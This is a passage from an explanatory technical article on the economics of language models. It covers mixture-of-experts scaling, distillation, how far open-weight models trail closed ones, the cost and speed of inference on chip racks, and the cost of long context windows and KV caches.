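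The Chinchilla rule is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models because it describes dense models, in which every parameter is active. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 670 per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter. Neither ratio shows directly whether DeepSeek trained it for longer than the optimum.

### Skills shrink better than facts

Two models with the same loss can have different strengths. On many tests, small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could do so, according to Scientific American. One study proposed a "densing law", under which ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months.

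Li argues that a smaller model can match a larger one on skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not on obscure facts. Better training can teach a general method that takes up less room in the model. It can't reduce the room needed for the year a particular museum opened, because that year can't be derived from anything else the model has stored. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits. Other researchers have found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so each date would take up between two and five parameters.

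The data support the distinction. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, scores on Li's questions improved by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month among models of the same size. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law would predict 1.29 points. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%, as expected if facts are spread across all the experts.

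This evidence comes from how developers have trained models so far, so it does not rule out more efficient ways of storing facts. A small model can also look facts up in documents instead of storing them. But the evidence helps explain why a small model can match a large one on a mathematics test and still do worse on questions about little-known people or places.

### Distillation: training on a larger model's outputs

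Developers can also improve a small model by distillation, in which a smaller or newer model (the student) trains on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher).

In ordinary pretraining, each position in a text has one correct answer, the token that actually came next. A teacher can supply more than that. Suppose a sentence begins "The patient has a". The teacher might give "fever" a probability of 60%, "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%. The training software runs the student on the same words, compares its probabilities with the teacher's, and calculates the loss:

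distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum runs over every possible next token. If the student gives the three words 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss is about 0.99. The minimum is about 0.90, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The software then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss and moves on to the next position. The teacher's less likely options are also useful, because their probabilities indicate how reasonable each alternative is.

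This version requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies selling a closed model usually withhold. A simpler version requires only the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, collects the answers, often discards those that fail some check, and trains the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The collected text is synthetic data, meaning training data that a model wrote. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled from larger models.

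DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, is an early example. It kept 97% of the ability of its teacher model, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to figures cited in Epoch AI's newsletter.

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also reported using R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and training an existing 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, it solved 47%. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the smaller model needs much less memory but only slightly less arithmetic per token.

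### The teacher's compute

Published training compute figures for distilled models normally exclude the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT's own training run used about one thirty-third of BERT's compute and produced a model with nearly the same ability. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took about 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

Generating the teacher's outputs adds relatively little to the total compute. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would use about 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 1% of its own pretraining compute. Nearly all of the missing compute went into training the teacher.

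Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher model depends on the question. A company that has already trained a large model to sell can leave that compute out when estimating how much each further student needs, which is little by comparison. For someone asking how much compute it takes to reach an ability for the first time, the total should include the teacher's training. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency are meant to answer something close to the second question, but they often use data that fit the first. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's own view, distillation and synthetic data may account for an important part of the measured gains, though some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

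Distillation loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, mistakes included, so distillation alone gives the student no way to surpass the teacher. Developers can go further by keeping only the teacher's correct answers, by combining several specialised teachers, as DeepSeek did for V4, or by following distillation with reinforcement learning. Each of these adds information that the teacher's raw outputs did not contain.

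### How far open-weight models trail

Distillation matters most for the wider industry in open-weight models, because their developers are usually behind and have stronger closed models to distill from. Analysts measure the gap in time by looking up when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

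*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4. Among earlier open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The comparison covers only publicly available models, so developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

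The measured lag depends more on the test than on the date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months in visual reasoning a month earlier. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

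Estimates also differ on whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is widening or narrowing. In September 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. Mozilla calculated that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would eventually close the gap. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that the gap had widened slightly.

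Most people could not run the open-weight models that come closest to the top themselves. Tom's Hardware reported that, on the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored about 23 points below. The four-month lag applies to very large models that users mostly access through a hosting company.

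### How much of the catching up is distillation?

Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax does not show how much distillation helped. The same argument arose over Kimi K3 in July 2026. thezvi thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but "nothing close to the whole story". Moonshot AI would have had reason to do it even if it helped only a little. On this view, much of the improvement came from making the model larger, and Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score exactly matched the existing trend for Chinese models.

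Moonshot AI gives more credit to design. According to The Indian Express, the company said two changes to the architecture made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute and data into ability. These explanations can all be true, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. The larger lag on private tests is consistent with both heavy distillation and ordinary preparation for well-known benchmarks.

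In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative. Less than six months later, in January 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 148, which is within the margin of error of GPT-5's score, after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about an eleventh of the compute. If some of Kimi K2.5's training data came from stronger closed models, part of that saving is compute that another company had already used.

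Li offers one way to look for such links from the outside, by comparing models' wrong answers about rare facts. Models that share an origin tend to make the same mistakes, so the comparison can distinguish a retrained version of a model from an independent one. The method is less suited to detecting distillation from, say, coding sessions. These contain few rare facts, so a student could learn a good deal from its teacher without picking up the teacher's characteristic mistakes.

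## What does a token cost to produce, and what does speed add?

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter estimates the calculations needed for each token, but a chip's speed is often limited by how fast it can move the model's parameters from memory to the circuits that do those calculations. While a model is writing an answer, moving the parameters usually takes longer than the calculations. The cost of a token therefore depends largely on how many users share each transfer, and faster service means that fewer users can share it.

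### Reading the input and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens together and stores intermediate results for each one in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the model can't generate them in parallel, and every step requires reading the parameters and the KV cache from memory again.

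During prefill, the chip loads the parameters once and applies them to thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. During decode, it loads the same parameters to produce only one token for each user, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the arithmetic circuits.

Epoch AI estimates the time for either stage with a simple rule:

time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time

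Using the larger of the two times instead of their sum works because a chip can load one layer's parameters while it is still calculating the previous layer. Often one time is also so much longer that adding the other would change little.

The difference between the stages helps explain why providers charge more for output than for input. The hosting company Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-R1. In *InferenceX v2*, a set of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) estimated that Crusoe's costs were at most $0.23 and $2.96, assuming that it used Nvidia's H200 chips and the best available methods. On those figures, an output token cost Crusoe about 13 times as much as an input token but sold for only four times as much.

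### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI applied its rule to Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely connected chips. Every request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A rack produces far fewer output tokens when inputs are longer.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the model takes up 500 GB. The rack's memory can deliver 576 TB per second, so reading the whole model takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to do this at every decode step, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 steps, which take at least 0.87 seconds.

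Each user adds little data to this. The KV cache for one request averages about 280 MB, and reading it at all 1,000 steps takes about half a millisecond in total. The arithmetic for one request takes about 1.5 milliseconds, with 1 millisecond for prefill and the rest for decode.

Epoch AI also assumes that the rack uses a method called chunked prefill. While decode keeps the memory busy, the arithmetic circuits work on the next batch's inputs, so the two stages overlap. For a batch of B users, the total time is the larger of these two amounts:

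- Data movement: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 1.5B milliseconds

The rack's speed is the batch's output, 1,000 × B tokens, divided by this time. The last column of the table is based on an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, or $216 an hour for the rack, with the full amount assigned to output tokens.

| Users in the batch | Time for the batch | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack | Cost per million output tokens |
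|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 | $52 |
| 100 | 919 ms | 1,090 | 109,000 | $0.55 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 767 | 667,000 | $0.09 |

Serving 100 users instead of one makes each batch take only 6% longer, so the cost per token falls by almost 99%. At 869 users, arithmetic takes as long as data movement. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes each user wait longer without increasing the rack's total output.

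Epoch AI's calculation is slightly inconsistent, using 0.3 milliseconds per user for decode arithmetic in one step and 0.5 in the final equation. With 0.3, the balance point would be about 1,090 users and the maximum about 770,000 tokens per second. The first row of the table is also too pessimistic for ideal hardware, because a mixture-of-experts model serving one user only has to load the experts that user's tokens select.

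Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture. The predictions fit best when they assumed 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak memory bandwidth, and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data with each other. With these corrections, the estimate for a well-filled rack is about 400,000 tokens per second, or $0.15 per million tokens at the same rent.

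Arithmetic limits a full rack, so arithmetic efficiency accounts for most of that reduction. 65% of 667,000 is about 433,000. For a small batch, the fixed delay matters more. Reading the model at 30% of peak bandwidth takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the delay brings the step to 7.9 milliseconds. A single user would receive about 127 tokens per second instead of 1,150.

The figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer than 72 chips. The $0.15 cost is a minimum that assumes the rack is fully loaded day and night. In May 2026, Moonshot AI charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that this price was close to cost. If so, idle capacity, longer requests and less efficient hardware would have to explain most of the gap between $0.15 and $4.

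### Why faster answers cost more

A provider can speed up its service by putting fewer users in each batch. In the idealised model, cutting the batch from 869 users to 100 gives each user about 42% more tokens per second, but cutting it from 100 to one adds only about 6%. Measured speed gains are larger, but they come with a very large loss of total output.

On November 23, 2026, MLCommons, the industry body that runs the MLPerf tests, published results for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's successor to the Blackwell racks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of the settings:

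| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |

Each user received tokens five times as fast at the second setting, but total output was only 1/61 as high. If both runs used the same number of chips, each token cost 61 times as much to produce.

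Commercial services usually operate between such extremes. Patel and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 running a coding workload on Nvidia's B200 chips. At 50 tokens per second for each user, a million output tokens cost about $0.56. At 125 tokens per second, 2.5 times as fast, they cost about $4, which is about seven times as much.

Anthropic's "fast mode" had a similar ratio when it launched with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Patel and colleagues, it ran the same model about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. They argue that smaller batches on the same chips would be enough to explain the difference, though some users suspected that Anthropic had new hardware. The similarity to DeepSeek-R1 makes the smaller-batch explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ and a price includes profit as well as cost.

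Paying for speed can still save money if something more expensive is waiting for the answer. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a coding agent runs its experiments on a rack that costs $3.3 million. If the agent's model were 2.5 times slower, the company would need 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work, which would add nearly $5 million.

Each combination of model and chip has its own curve showing how the cost per token rises with speed. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) calculated these curves for popular models by searching over batch sizes and ways of dividing a model among chips. The calculation includes the bandwidth and delay of the network between chips because a provider can also speed up an answer by spreading the work across more chips, which then have to exchange more results.

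List prices do not always follow these curves. When Patel and colleagues surveyed companies hosting DeepSeek-R1, Crusoe charged $5.40 per million output tokens at 36 tokens per second, while Nebius charged $6 at 167. Nebius ran a 4-bit version of the model, and Crusoe an 8-bit one. Patel and colleagues also found that serving the model economically at such a high speed requires speculative decoding.

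### Getting more tokens from the same chips

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from a single reading of the main model's parameters. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the main model accepts only the first three, it replaces the fourth with its own, so one step has produced four tokens. Checking the four proposed tokens takes little longer than producing one, because most of the time is spent loading the parameters.

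Some models make the guesses themselves, using extra components trained along with the rest of the model, a technique called multi-token prediction. Patel and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, as one would expect when the main model checks every guess.

Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple decode speed at a given batch size. Prefill gets no faster, so the overall improvement is 1.6 to 2 times. The savings can be much larger for a fast service. In one comparison by Patel and colleagues, multi-token prediction reduced the cost of DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, counting input and output together. On GB300 chips at 150 tokens per second per user, it reduced the cost from $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21.

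A method that triples decode speed can reduce cost 21-fold because it also allows larger batches. Without the method, a provider can reach 150 tokens per second only by serving very few users at a time. The method generates several tokens per step, so each step can take longer and serve many more users.

The benefit shrinks when batches are large, because checking the guesses uses arithmetic capacity that is no longer idle. It is also smaller for mixture-of-experts models, because the guessed tokens may select different experts, so the chip has more parameters to load.

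Quantization also reduces data movement by storing each number with fewer bits. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 would occupy 1,000 GB, and each reading would take 1.74 milliseconds instead of 0.87. Using fewer bits per parameter also leaves more memory for users' KV caches, and recent chips do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit. In tests by Patel and colleagues, a GB300 rack had up to 65 times the performance of the older H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit ones. That suggests lower precision increases performance by about half, although the two maximums may not occur at the same speed.

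Rounding the numbers can make the model less accurate. The 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher than the 4-bit version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Current models solve these problems so easily that the test could miss a larger loss of accuracy on difficult work. Patel and colleagues plan to add harder problems.

Many providers also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. This keeps a long new input from interrupting the answers that other users are already receiving, but the KV cache then has to cross the network before decode can begin. Patel and colleagues found that separation produced more tokens per chip at almost every speed on Nvidia systems. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only at low speeds, which they attribute to poorly optimised software.

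The best division of chips between prefill and decode depends on the speed a provider wants to offer. For requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, some of the cheapest configurations had seven prefill groups for every two decode groups. Some of the fastest had one prefill group for every four decode groups, because few inputs arrived at once but each answer still required about a thousand quick decode steps.

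Large racks help in a different way, by letting more chips share one copy of a model. If 32 chips hold one copy of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters and a large batch uses all the experts, each chip reads about 21 billion parameters per step. If those 32 chips instead hold four copies, each spread over eight chips, each chip reads about 84 billion. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a chip in a GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second, where batches are small, the advantage almost disappeared.

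### Why FLOP per second is a poor measure of serving capacity

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with the H100 helps show how much memory matters, because the two chips have the same processor and peak arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 TB per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and its capacity as 141 GB instead of 80. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The 43% increase in bandwidth can't explain all of that gain, so the extra capacity, which allows larger batches, probably helped too.

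A measured gain in tokens per dollar applies only at a particular speed of service. Patel and colleagues found that at 40 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's Blackwell generation produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation, Hopper. At 116 tokens per second, it produced 65 times as many.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on a fixed workload. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the index estimates how many agents' requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new ones. It accounts for arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. Memory size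 matters because long conversations fill the memory with KV cache, and providers then have to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks, as SemiAnalysis notes.

On this index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s, a much larger advantage than its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic implies. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) applied the index to estimates of all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips accounted for half of the computing power but 73% of the inference capacity.

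These capacities are modeled from the hardware, not measured, and they leave out differences in software. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved about half the predicted output. This would not affect the growth rate if older chips fell short by a similar proportion. But if software for the newest chips is less mature, usable capacity grew by less than 4.6 times.

Growth in total inference capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the capacity added keeps growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually fall towards 3.3× a year. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement. In Epoch AI's model, the Vera Rubin chip has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

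Memory bandwidth has also grown faster than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that total bandwidth, calculated by multiplying the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each, has grown 4.1× a year, or between 4.0× and 4.5× depending on which versions of some chips buyers chose. In its May article, it estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.4× a year. That figure describes a longer trend than the 2.6-fold increase, which covers a single year and only 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects inference capacity for a fixed model and request length to grow in the long run only as fast as the slower of bandwidth and computing power, because computing power becomes the limit again once bandwidth is plentiful.

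The bandwidth total includes chips that may not be running yet and excludes chips with memory directly on the processor, such as those from Groq and Cerebras. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a Groq chip can move 150 TB of data per second, compared with 8 TB for a B200. On-chip memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many such chips.

Greater bandwidth also does little to speed up the fastest services. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while memory latency, the delay before requested data starts to arrive, has not improved. This delay matters when each token takes less than about a millisecond. Software can still remove other delays. TileRT, a program that runs the whole decode process as one continuous job on the chip, reached up to 500 tokens per second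 per user with a 744-billion-parameter model on a single B200 server.

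## Why do context windows grow if long inputs are expensive?

The costs calculated for Kimi K2.6 are for inputs of 8,000 tokens. Current flagship models accept about a million. Each token takes more computation when the input is that long, but agents need long inputs, and better model designs and the reuse of earlier computation have made them affordable.

### From 4,000 tokens to a million

In June 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a context window of 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, and the standard version of GPT-4 had 8,000. Claude 2 reached 100,000 a month later, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 2 million in May 2024. Epoch AI fitted a trend to models whose windows were among the ten longest at their release. It found that window length grew about 30× a year from mid-2023 to June 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 10× to 50×.

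Flagship windows have hardly grown since. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of 1 million tokens in March 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the same size for that model, released in September 2026, and OpenAI lists 1.05 million for GPT-6 Astra. If windows had grown 30× a year, they would have passed 100 million tokens by September 2026. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Kai Williams gave an 80% probability that frontier windows would stay around one million tokens, which looks right so far. Some developers advertise larger windows, such as Meta's 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout.

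Cost is one reason for the pause. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*.

The context window has to hold the output as well as the input. GPT-6 Astra's window of 1.05 million tokens allows up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

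Some providers charge more per token for long inputs:

| Model | Date of price | Standard price per million tokens, input / output | Price for long inputs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | $3 / $15 | $6 / $22.50 | 200,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | $5 / $25 | Same | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 / $50 | $20 / $75 | 272,000 tokens |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2026 | $2 / $12 | $4 / $18 | 200,000 tokens |

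These surcharges apply to the whole request, not just to the tokens above the threshold. For GPT-6 Astra, an input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, while one of 273,000 costs $5.46.

Surcharges for long inputs are becoming less common. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 now processes up to one million tokens* reported that Anthropic introduced one with Sonnet 4's million-token window. Anthropic dropped it seven months later for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google Cloud lists a single rate for each Gemini 4 model, though a footnote on the same page still mentions higher rates above 200,000 tokens. OpenAI seems to have kept its surcharge. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, applies only below 272,000 tokens.

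A provider can charge a flat price per token even if its own cost per token varies with input length. It may be averaging over all its customers, most of whom send much shorter inputs.

### How much of the window can a model use well?

A model that accepts a million tokens may still make mistakes about what they contain. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80% on two tests. In Fiction.liveBench, the model answers questions about a long story. In MRCR, it has to find one particular passage in a long conversation that contains similar passages as distractors. For each test, Epoch AI fitted a line to accuracy at different input lengths to find the 80% point, then averaged the two results.

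| Model | Release | Advertised window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

The model with the longest context window was among the worst at using it. Over the nine months to June 2025, the longest input that the top models could handle with 80% accuracy grew more than 250-fold, much faster than context windows did. Epoch AI could not estimate the annual rate precisely because the data covered less than a year and only a few models got past 100,000 tokens.

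The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is partly an extrapolation, since Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. It also depends on the easiest version of MRCR, which has only one distractor. On the hardest version, with seven, the model scored above 80% only on inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

Newer models have largely solved that kind of retrieval. OpenAI's eight-needle test seems to be the same hard version. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to 1 million.

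But finding a passage is easier than doing consistent work over a long session. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Users had a similar problem in long chats, where a model would keep returning to its earlier mistakes until they started a new conversation. High retrieval scores don't show whether the 2026 models still have these problems.

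### The two costs of length

Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which work in parallel and let the model refer back to earlier tokens. For every token, a head computes a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. The head compares each new token with the keys of all the tokens before it. An input of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons per head, and an input of 2,000 requires about 2 million. Doubling the input therefore quadruples the attention work, while the work done with the model's parameters only doubles.

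Epoch AI uses this formula for one token:

attention FLOP = 2 × (key size + value size) × earlier tokens × heads × layers

Kimi K2.6 has 64 attention heads in each of 61 layers, and each key and value contains 128 numbers, so processing a token takes about 2 million FLOP of attention for every earlier token. The model's 32 billion active parameters require 64 billion FLOP per token, so attention needs as much arithmetic as the parameters after 32,000 earlier tokens. In an 8,000-token input, the average token has 4,000 others before it, and attention needs only about an eighth as much arithmetic as the parameters. In a 128,000-token input, it needs twice as much. Attention also runs more slowly per operation in Epoch AI's example, because it uses 8-bit numbers and the parameters use 4-bit ones.

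The other cost is memory. The model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, whose size is:

KV cache in bytes = numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens × users

Kimi K2.6 caches a compressed entry of about 512 numbers per token in each layer, at one byte per number. Across 61 layers, that is about 31 KB per token. Epoch AI puts the total at about 265 MiB for one user with 8,500 tokens. The cache grows in proportion to the input, so a user with 128,000 tokens needs roughly 4 GB.

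Batching doesn't reduce the cache data read per user, because each user has a separate cache and the rack has to read all of them at every step. With 8,500 tokens each, the caches of 100 users add about 28 GB to the 500 GB of parameters. With 128,000 tokens each, they add about 400 GB, which nearly doubles the data the rack has to read.

Long inputs also limit how much a provider gains from large batches. In Epoch AI's model, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users with 25,000-token inputs, compared with 869 users with 8,000-token inputs.

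### Storing less for each token

Kimi K2.6's cache is small for a model of its shape. In the original form of attention, every head stores its own key and value. With 64 heads, each layer would store 16,384 numbers per token, and a single user with 128,000 tokens would need 128 GB. The table compares this with two designs that store less, and only the last row describes the actual model.

| Design | Numbers stored per token in each layer | KV cache at 128,000 tokens |
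|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-head attention | 16,384 | 128 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 16 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 512 | 4 GB |

Grouped-query attention makes several heads share one key and one value for each token. With 64 heads in eight groups, the cache shrinks to an eighth of its size. The heads still do their comparisons separately, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same. However, heads in the same group can no longer store different information about a token, which can make the model slightly less accurate. Some developers use fewer than eight groups. For example, MiniMax M3 has only four sets of keys and values in each layer.

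Multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers for each token. During decode, when the model writes its answer, it does the comparisons directly on these lists, because otherwise it would have to expand them again for every new token. Each list has 512 numbers, while an ordinary key for one head has 128, so attention takes about three to four times as much arithmetic. This is usually a good trade because memory bandwidth is the limit during decode. During prefill, where arithmetic is the limit, the model expands the lists once and uses keys of normal size.

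### Looking at fewer tokens

Neither design changes the number of comparisons, so attention work still grows with the square of the input length. Sparse attention reduces that work by letting each token use only a selection of the earlier ones. If a model uses 2,000 tokens out of 128,000, the main attention step needs 64 times less work. The overall saving is smaller because the model first has to select those tokens, usually by giving all of them a quick, rough score. The model also has to keep the whole cache, since a token that is irrelevant now may matter later. If the rough score misses an important token, the model writes the next part of its answer without it.

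Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates after each token. Memory use then stays constant, and computation grows only in proportion to the input's length. But a fixed summary can't hold every detail of a growing text, so exact recall suffers. Developers therefore tend to combine linear attention with ordinary attention. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B uses a form of linear attention in some layers and ordinary attention in the others. The cache still grows with the input, but more slowly, because fewer layers add to it.

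### Reusing work with prompt caching

An agent calls a model many times in one session. It might read a file, run a test, look at the result and edit the file, and at each step it sends the model the whole conversation so far. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache from the previous call, so the model processes only the new text instead of the whole conversation again.

Prompt caching works only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. A change near the beginning alters the results for everything after it, so the model has to recompute the rest. Caching also doesn't reduce the memory the model has to read while it writes its answer.

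Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 coding sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens. These people were probably heavier users than average. Epoch AI cites other data in which a typical agentic coding request has about 25,000 input tokens and an average request of any kind has about 6,000.

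In one test on Nvidia's B300 chips with 384 simultaneous sessions, 91% of the input was already in the chips' own memory. On the B200, which has less memory, the figure was 73% with only 196 sessions, and about another 20% came from the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much larger.

Requests also have to reach the chips that hold their cached data. In a test of MiniMax M3, one setup divided the cache into four parts. When a session with 300,000 tokens returned to the wrong part, the system had to recompute everything. Only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have.

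Providers pass on much of the saving. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens. This is 5% of the $8 price for new input, down from 10% for GPT-6 Astra. Cached input for Gemini 4 models also costs 5% of the normal price. Anthropic cut the price of cached input for its Fable models from $1 in June 2026 to $0.25 in September, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page now lists $0.20, or 2.5% of the normal input price.

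Storing the input usually costs extra. In its *Flagship models* price list, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to cache input for GPT-6.2 Astra for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours, instead of the normal $8 for input. At the 30-minute rate, caching saves money the first time the agent reuses the text. Sending a million tokens twice costs $16 without caching and $10.40 with it.

### How input length changes the world's capacity

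Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all those sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each request had 1,000 output tokens. The last two columns follow from Epoch AI's figures.

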